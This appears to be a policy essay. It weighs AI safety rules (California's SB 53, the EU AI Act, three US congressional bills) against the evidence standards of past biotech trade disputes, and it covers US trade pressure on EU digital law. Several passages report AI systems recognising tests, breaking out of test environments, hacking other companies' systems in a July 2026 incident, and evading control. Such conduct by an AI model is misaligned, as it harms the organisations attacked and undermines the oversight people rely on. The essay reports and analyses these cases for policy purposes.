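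The group used the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, to sort the risks. Evidence already showed clearly that AI enabled scams, produced sexual images of people without their consent and made biased decisions. The evidence on AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control over AI was growing but unclear. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others thought they might arrive within months. Governments therefore faced an "evidence dilemma", because early measures might prove unnecessary and late ones might come after the damage.

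The group advised governments to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. In the hormone cases, trade tribunals had similarly distinguished the hormones farmers add to beef from those that occur in it naturally.

The report also described what developers and researchers had learned since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in one evaluation. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out the need for them. Models could often detect when they were being tested, so the results might understate the danger.

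These findings support Wiener's argument that the danger was growing while legislators debated it. They also show that companies kept testing without SB 1047. But the public had to trust the companies' own accounts of many of the results, and the group recalled that tobacco companies had suppressed research on smoking. It recommended that companies disclose more, that outsiders check their claims, and that governments collect reports of harm.

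### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as protecting the public while helping innovation. The legislative analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it a "very light-touch approach" and compares it with its predecessor:

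| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Those using over 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Risk assessment | Required before release, with reasonable safeguards | The developer publishes its own method and a summary of the results |
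| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside audit | Required | Not required; the developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for repeat offences | $1 million |

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It protects employees who report serious risks. California did not have to prove that any model was dangerous, because the law did not restrict any models. Companies must explain how they assess catastrophic risk, but they do not have to prove that their models are safe.

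SB 53 still had opponents, including the industry groups Chamber of Progress and Silicon Valley Leadership Group, while Anthropic supported it. To meet objections, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and required some kinds of incident to be reported only if they cause actual harm. The last change makes the bill less useful for gathering evidence, because near misses are often the first sign of a rare danger.

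People who want stricter rules have also criticized SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Companies may also redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, though they must keep the full text for five years. In the first hormone dispute, the EU could not see the American and Canadian assessments of MGA because they were confidential. A regulator that relies on SB 53's public documents could have a similar problem.

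### The AI Act on American lists of trade barriers

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) publishes an annual report on foreign trade barriers. Listing a law there has no direct legal effect, but it shows what the US government may try to change. NetChoice's *Trump's USTR Puts America First* (2025), a commentary by an industry group, notes that the 2025 edition added the AI Act as a new compliance burden. The group had criticised the 2024 edition, published under President Biden, for sidestepping much of Europe's digital regulation.

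USTR (2026) submitted the next edition on 31 March 2026. St. Louis (2026), in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, reports that this edition lists the AI Act again, together with AI policies in five other jurisdictions. USTR complained that most of those five favour local industry, for example through Japan's subsidies for its own AI infrastructure. The report also covers the EU's restrictions on growth hormones and GM food, which American officials have fought at the WTO since the 1990s.

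Industry groups and think tanks had asked for such entries. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, wanted USTR to list the AI Act and other European digital measures and then negotiate over them. It argued that a draft EU cybersecurity scheme would breach GATS by requiring suppliers to have a local presence. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) asked USTR to look at digital regulation and measures on emerging technologies. CCIA's *2025 Digital Trade Barriers in the EU* (2025), a list compiled by a computer industry association, identifies the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms, as a major concern.

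These groups complained mainly about cost and unequal treatment, whereas SB 1047's critics had questioned the science. But predictions of cost need evidence too. According to the law firm King & Spalding, a European Commission research brief concedes that "only implementation can answer" how the AI Act's burdens fall on different firms. So critics who call the Act ruinous are also making a forecast, at least about duties that do not yet apply.

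In *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report*, the consumer group Public Citizen objects that the annual list is a "value judgment" about which policies matter. The objection is fair because USTR can list a law without showing that the law is unnecessary or discriminatory.

The most direct American attack on the AI Act came in spring 2025. According to The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show they comply with the Act. The Commission published the final version that July, and the duties it covers took effect in August as planned. Most large American developers signed it, but Meta refused.

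### Section 301 and the fines on American companies

A stronger US instrument is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets USTR investigate a foreign practice and retaliate against it with tariffs or other restrictions. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, explains the procedure. A company can petition USTR for an investigation, or USTR can start one itself. A committee of officials from several agencies then holds hearings and recommends a response, and the public may comment on the proposed retaliation.

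USTR does not have to find that the foreign government broke a treaty or show serious injury. A practice can count as "unreasonable" if it is unfair and burdens American commerce. USTR also does not have to ask whether the foreign law protects anyone from a real danger, so a government with an excellent risk assessment could still face retaliation.

ITIF prefers a negotiated solution but supports investigating the Digital Markets Act if talks fail. Its main evidence is that five of the seven companies the EU has designated under that law are American. It also objects that the EU presumes certain conduct harmful and does not let companies defend that conduct by showing that it benefits competition. This objection resembles the complaint about strong precaution, but the alleged danger here is to competition rather than to health or safety.

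The US government has since moved closer to using Section 301. In December 2025 the EU fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, its law on online content. USTR then threatened to use "every tool at its disposal" against EU rules on American service companies, as China Daily's *US threatens to retaliate against EU tech regulation* (2025) reported. In July 2026 members of Congress asked for an investigation of both digital laws, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

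Two days after that report, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers. On 24 July, President Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and said he expected to impose high tariffs. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是"301调查"？* (冯, 2026) quotes trade consultant Yan Guangpu's warning that the tariffs might fall on European exporters with no connection to technology. Tariffs in the hormone dispute similarly fell on the makers of Roquefort, who had no connection to hormone-treated beef.

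Shea (2026), in *EU trade deal may face new hurdle*, reports that an American trade investigation of the EU opened in March 2026 was about excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules. None of the American investigations or tariff threats was about the AI Act, which so far has faced only listing and lobbying. That could change when the Commission first fines an American developer under the Act, since fines provoked the threats over the other two laws.

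### Digital terms in trade deals

The EU and the United States agreed on a trade framework in July 2025, which averted a 30 per cent American tariff on European goods. In a joint statement that August, they promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not mention the AI Act. The EU confirmed that it would not charge online services for their use of telecoms networks, and both sides agreed not to tax electronic transmissions.

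The two sides have since disagreed about what they promised. Bloomberg Government's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025) quotes the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that the agreement contains language against discrimination toward American digital companies. The Commission maintains that it never put its digital laws up for negotiation. Covington's *US EU trade framework outcome and next steps* (2026) notes that the lack of a binding legal text allows conflicting interpretations.

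Smaller economies have accepted firmer terms. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of reciprocal trade agreements examined in annual trade barrier report* (2026) counts nine signed agreements, including ones with Malaysia, Indonesia and Argentina. Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. South Korea, which has only a framework, promised that its rules on online platforms would not discriminate against them. Such a clause would not stop a country from requiring safety tests for AI, but the US government could cite it if the tests applied mostly to American developers.

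### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

American pressure may be one reason the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in July 2026. The timing gives this some support. In July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but in November, after the trade deal, the Commission proposed one. It also knew the US government disliked the Act.

Europe also had strong reasons of its own for the delay, above all that the technical standards were unfinished. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, and no later than the dates now in the law. In an open letter in July 2025, more than forty European business leaders had asked for a two-year pause, and Sweden's prime minister had also called for a delay. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in an influential report that regulation was holding back European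 technology companies.

The details of the amendment also suggest that American pressure was not the main cause of the delay. The US Mission had attacked the code for general-purpose models, but the duties for those models took effect on time, and the EU kept them. It postponed rules on uses such as hiring and exam marking, which affect many European companies. The same amendment banned AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent. American pressure probably strengthened the case for delay, but the missing standards and European industry's complaints would explain the postponement on their own.

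### Why a WTO ruling is unlikely to settle the quarrel

The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. Every WTO member must agree to fill a seat, and the United States has blocked all appointments since 2017. The US complains that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers, treated its own past rulings as precedent and took too long. The terms of two of the three remaining Appellate Body members ended in December 2019. Since then, a losing government has been able to block a panel's ruling by appealing.

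The EU and China can instead take appeals to arbitrators under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which dates from 2020 and now covers more than fifty WTO members, but not the United States. If the US government challenged the AI Act, the two sides could still agree to arbitration for that one case, but neither would have to.

The US government also has little reason to bring a WTO case when Section 301 is faster and lets it make the decision itself. In 1999 a WTO panel upheld the Section 301 law itself, largely because the United States had promised not to declare a breach of WTO rules before the WTO had ruled. Another panel found in 2020 that American tariffs on Chinese goods under Section 301 broke WTO rules, and the United States blocked that ruling by appealing. It could do the same if the EU won a case against American tariffs imposed over EU digital laws.

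Since 2021, the EU has been able to retaliate against a country that appeals to block a panel ruling in the EU's favour and refuses arbitration. But retaliating would deepen the dispute instead of settling it. WTO arbitrators sharply reduced the American claim in the hormone dispute, but there might be no neutral body able to limit retaliation in a dispute over AI.

### Likely objections and the best replies

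Opponents will probably keep arguing that the feared harms are speculative. In the first hormone ruling, the Appellate Body agreed that theoretical uncertainty alone is not a risk a government can assess. The best reply is to cite what developers have found in their own models. These findings concern particular models and abilities, so they are more specific than the general cancer studies the EU relied on in that case. But a test score does not show how likely anyone is to misuse a model, so a regulator should claim only what the tests support, usually a potential for harm.

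If a government has no assessment of its own, opponents will compare it to Austria or Mexico. The EU could answer that the TBT Agreement and GATS do not require a formal assessment, but it would then have little to say about whether its rules are necessary. It would do better to adopt an existing review, such as the International AI Safety Report, and explain in writing how the findings support each duty. A California legislative committee did something similar when it analysed SB 53 largely in terms of the expert group's recommendations.

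A threshold based on computation is easy to attack, as Newsom showed. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise governments to change the measure as well as the number when technology changes. The AI Act lets the Commission consider other signs of danger, including a model's test results and number of users. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, although only the legislature can adopt them. A regulator that uses these powers can defend its threshold as a provisional filter.

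Opponents of the AI Act could propose California's SB 53 as a less restrictive alternative, arguing that it targets many of the same dangers and requires only disclosure. The EU's best reply is that an alternative must protect equally well, and that SB 53 lets companies choose their own assessment methods, and no official routinely checks the results. This reply will persuade a tribunal only if European officials examine developers' tests rather than just file the paperwork.

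The charge of hidden protectionism has most political force in Washington, because the largest developers are American. Unequal effects do not prove that a government meant to protect its own industry, and the Appellate Body cleared the EU of that charge in the hormone dispute. The AI Act also applies to European developers such as the French company Mistral. California is an even better reply to the charge, because it adopted a computation threshold and safety duties for its own industry, which according to Newsom includes 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The EU would weaken this defence if it enforced the Act more strictly against American developers than against European ones.

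## Three AI rules tested against the biotech standards

A regulator can apply the tests from the hormone and GMO cases to its own AI rules before an opponent does. By December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three increasingly strict kinds of rule: a duty to evaluate models and report incidents, government approval before release, and limits on how fast models' abilities may grow. Based on the evidence about AI-enabled cyberattacks, the duty to evaluate and report would pass easily. Requiring approval would pass for models that have shown dangerous abilities in tests. Limits on how fast abilities grow would fail as a permanent rule, though a temporary limit might be defensible.

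The biotech tests are a demanding yardstick for these rules, but Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement would more likely govern them. A rule that passes the biotech tests should be easier to defend elsewhere, though failing them would not necessarily make it unlawful.

### The proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

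The mildest of the three rules is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes the July 2026 version, which she has since revised. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish its risk assessments and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and undergo a yearly audit. The very largest would have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safeguards continuously. The bill also contains emergency powers, but the rule tested here is the duty to evaluate and report.

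Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and it too relies on independent verifiers.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

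The trade rulings suggest five questions to ask of each rule:

- Has the government named a specific harm, and is its evidence about that harm?
- Has it assessed both the hazard and people's exposure to it?
- Has it answered assessments that reached the opposite conclusion?
- Does the evidence support this measure rather than a milder one?
- Is the measure provisional, with research under way and a review date?

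The EU lost the first hormone case because its cancer studies were too general. Mexico had not estimated exposure, which is a step in the Codex checklist, and Austria could not explain why it disagreed with the EU's scientists. The fifth question matters only for a government that lacks a complete risk assessment and so has to rely on Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement.

### The evidence on cyberattacks

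The July text in Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm could come from a model helping someone make a cyber weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Help counts only if it is not otherwise publicly available, which builds in the idea of marginal risk. This description of the harm is far more specific than the EU's claim in 1998 that hormones can cause cancer.

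There is good evidence of the hazard. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 described a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. It added that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their operations.

In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. Anthropic said in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, that it would not release Mythos generally. It gave selected organisations access to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, credits the model's "unprecedented cyber capabilities" with changing the debate in Washington, where White House officials had spent months dismissing such risks.

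Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one.

Exposure is harder to assess. An assessor would have to estimate how many attackers could get hold of the model, how often its safeguards would fail, how many organisations run unpatched software, and what a successful attack would cost. The assessor would then subtract the attacks that would have happened anyway with older tools or freely available models.

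Some of this information comes from real incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. A developer sees only the attacks that pass through its own service, so such figures are a minimum. They also do not show how many attacks would have failed without AI.

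An OpenAI model was behind a hack in July 2026, and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the model as "rogue". A bill to let the government shut down risky models followed within days. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how the agents in the incident, which also involved the AI company Hugging Face, had behaved and worked together. The incident shows that AI agents can break into real systems, but one case cannot establish how often this will happen or how much damage to expect.

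The evidence therefore establishes a potential for harm, which is all the SPS Agreement requires for food. It would not meet the agreement's stricter test for pests and diseases, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely AI is to cause a billion-dollar attack.

A regulator would also have to answer the argument that AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers, since a model that finds a weakness can help repair it. The International AI Safety Report did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more. A rule that kept a model from everyone might leave hospitals and banks less safe than a rule that gave them early access.

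### Loss of human control

The evidence that people could lose control of AI systems is more indirect. The hazard is a model that pursues a goal its developer did not want and can evade attempts to stop it. Exposure depends on what the model can access and how closely people monitor it. Researchers have mostly studied this danger in artificial tests, which models can sometimes recognise as tests.

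Much of the remaining evidence consists of developers' own arguments that their models are safe. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage, and thought it generally presented its evidence clearly. But METR (2026) judged that a separate report from February 2026, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions.

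In the terms of the trade cases, a badly supported reassurance suggests that the evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment, though it is not evidence of danger. It would help a government defend a provisional measure but not a permanent one.

The July hack makes loss of control less speculative than it was during the argument over SB 1047. Senator Schiff wrote in September that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). But an attack that people can detect and stop is very different from a lasting loss of control. To infer the risk of the second from the first, a regulator has to predict how quickly models will improve and whether oversight will keep up.

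### Who holds the evidence

The companies have most of the information needed for that prediction. The best example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and benchmark scores. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

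METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

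Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. METR also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

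The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was making the company's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

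The difference matters because a company may promise extra precautions once its models reach a certain threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In November, a UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report (White, 2026). She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

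The EU faced a similar problem with the confidential assessments of the hormone MGA. The imbalance is greater with AI, because a company may hold evidence that no government has seen. Anthropic reasonably fears that publication would help competitors, and it could also spread dangerous methods. Neither concern is a good reason to keep the evidence from a regulator bound to secrecy. A company that withholds the evidence is also in a poor position to complain that the government has too little.

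### How the rules score

The table applies the five questions to each rule, with cyberattack as the harm.

| | Evaluate and report | Approval before release | Limits on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specific harm** | Yes | Yes, if the criteria for approval name it | Weak, because the limits could cover every ability |
| **Hazard and exposure** | Good evidence of hazard; the reports would help to measure exposure | Good evidence of hazard, little on exposure | The same, plus an uncertain estimate of speed |
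| **Contrary assessments** | Few to answer | The argument that defenders need the models | That argument, and METR's finding of low risk from the July models |
| **Milder measures** | Voluntary reporting would reveal less | Emergency orders or limited access might be enough for many models | Rules about cyber abilities or human oversight would be more direct |
| **Provisional** | Not essential | Refusals should be open to review | Essential |

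### Evaluation and incident reports

The duty to evaluate and report does well against the biotech standards because it restricts little. A company could still sell its model, and the government would get the information it needs to decide whether to do more.

The industry group NetChoice objected to an earlier version of this approach. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes its policy director as saying that an "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. This is a fair argument for strict confidentiality but not for voluntary reporting, because Anthropic chose to give METR access and another company could refuse. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let verifiers see unredacted records while allowing companies to remove trade secrets from what they publish. The bill is weaker in letting developers choose and hire their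 own verifiers, though it would have a government auditor report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

Both sides of the dispute over "evidence-based AI policy" also accept a reporting duty. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that if governments demand too much evidence before regulating, they will systematically neglect certain risks. Its examples are tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy served to delay rules and protect industry. It argues that regulators should first help people find, study and debate the risks of AI. It lists 15 goals for doing so and finds that the EU, the United States, China and four other countries could all do more.

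Bommasani and colleagues put more emphasis on evidence as the foundation of policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that scientific understanding should inform the rules and that the rules should help produce evidence faster. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was a co-author.

Both groups want governments to make companies reveal more, so they are closer than the word "pitfalls" suggests. They disagree about what a government may restrict in the meantime. The tobacco example does not settle this, because the US Surgeon General had concluded by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, and the industry was resisting evidence that already existed. A fair history would also include warnings that turned out to be wrong. But Casper and colleagues are right that a high standard of proof favours whoever controls the evidence, and the redactions in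 METR's report show how that can happen with AI.

Article 5.7 is a compromise between the two positions. It lets a government act on incomplete evidence if it also seeks more. A government that had required no evaluations or incident reports would struggle to show that it was seeking more evidence.

### Approval before release

Requiring approval would shift the burden of proof to the developer, which would have to satisfy the government before selling its model. The evidence about Mythos supports this shift for models that can carry out a complex cyberattack, but not equally for every advanced model, since some may have no unusual ability to hack. Denmark's uniform rule on added vitamins failed for a similar reason. The MONITOR Act would be easier to defend if it let a model that passed a quick test of its cyber abilities go on sale without further review.

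A milder alternative would let companies release models and allow the government to intervene in an emergency. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. These limits are stricter than those in Article 5.7, which sets no fixed period.

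Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

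Emergency powers would restrict trade less than requiring approval in advance, but would not protect as well against a sudden danger. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no order can recall the copies. If the model stays on the developer's own computers, the government can cut off access later, so the case for advance approval is weaker.

Approval before release would also miss some dangers. In her office's statement introducing the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A model can do that before anyone applies to release it. The SAFE draft addresses this by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally.

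The US government already practises a kind of approval. In mid-2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, believes this established government approval as a practice. An informal practice is harder to challenge than a law, as the complainants in the GMO case found. A statute with published criteria would be better, even for developers.

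The agency would also need enough staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an earlier proposal, points out that requiring approval is effective only if CAISI can keep pace with every major release. An understaffed agency might approve models without proper review or let applications pile up, as they did in Europe. The commentary adds that because there are only about five leading developers, government evaluators might be faster and more independent than private ones.

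### A hypothetical example

Even a good assessment of cyber risk would probably give a wide range of estimates. The measures that range can justify depend on how much risk the government has chosen to accept.

Suppose, hypothetically, that assessors estimate the extra chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack if a developer releases a certain model to everyone. They put it at between 1 and 20 in 1,000 each year. If the developer instead limits the model to vetted users, the chance falls by 90 per cent, to between 0.1 and 2 in 1,000. Three governments use the same estimate:

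| Highest yearly risk the government accepts | General release (1 to 20 in 1,000) | Vetted users only (0.1 to 2 in 1,000) | What the estimate supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in 1,000 | Acceptable | Acceptable | No restriction |
| 5 in 1,000 | Uncertain | Acceptable | Vetted users only |
| 0.5 in 1,000 | Too dangerous | Uncertain | A temporary refusal while researchers narrow the range |

The government that accepts 5 in 1,000 could not justify refusing the model outright, because limiting it to vetted users would meet its standard even at the top of the estimated range. The strictest government could justify a refusal, because it cannot be sure that a milder measure would meet its standard. All three governments must use the same figures, because a government's chosen level of protection must not influence the estimate.

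The July version of the FRONTIER Act set the level differently, by having verifiers check whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. In the example, general release would bring an expected loss of $1 million to $20 million a year if the attack cost exactly $1 billion. A popular model's benefits could easily exceed that, so this standard would rarely stop a release unless the feared attack was much worse.

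### Limits on growth

A limit on how fast models improve is hard to justify by the risk of cyberattacks alone. It could slow progress in medicine and mathematics as well as hacking, and CAISI could address hacking more directly by restricting access to the models best at it. A limit might also protect the leading companies by preventing slower developers, perhaps foreign ones, from catching up.

The best argument for a limit is that the other measures take time. Evaluators need weeks to test a model, and organisations need longer to repair the weaknesses it can find. If models improve faster than people can do either, evaluation and approval stop working. On this view, a limit would support the milder rules instead of replacing them, as Australia's plain packaging worked alongside its tobacco taxes. White reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a speed limit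 on AI systems that improve themselves. A company's support weakens the objection that no developer could work under a limit, though it does not prove that one is necessary.

METR's estimate that one leading developer made about two years' progress in one year gives this argument some support. But the estimate measures speed rather than harm, and nobody has shown at what speed testing or oversight would fail. The estimates also vary, so a company might exceed a limit under one method and comply under another. CAISI would need an agreed measure of progress before it could enforce any limit fairly, but METR had to rely on Anthropic's own version of a public index.

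The SAFE draft would also let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which is a milder measure. It addresses loss of control more directly than a limit on growth would. CAISI could, for instance, require people to review important changes to the next model and plant errors to see whether the reviewers notice. If they kept missing the errors as the work sped up, CAISI would have evidence that oversight alone was not enough and a reason to slow the work down.

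The draft only creates a power to impose limits, and a tribunal would judge how CAISI used it. That is an advantage over Mexico's decree, which fixed the outcome in advance. But an opponent could point out that emergency orders would be available almost immediately, while most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider much too long given the pace of AI. The delay would be easier to defend if CAISI used it to develop a measure of progress and run trials of human oversight. If CAISI found signs of danger sooner, the most defensible limit would apply to a particular kind of research, expire within a few months and specify what evidence would end it.
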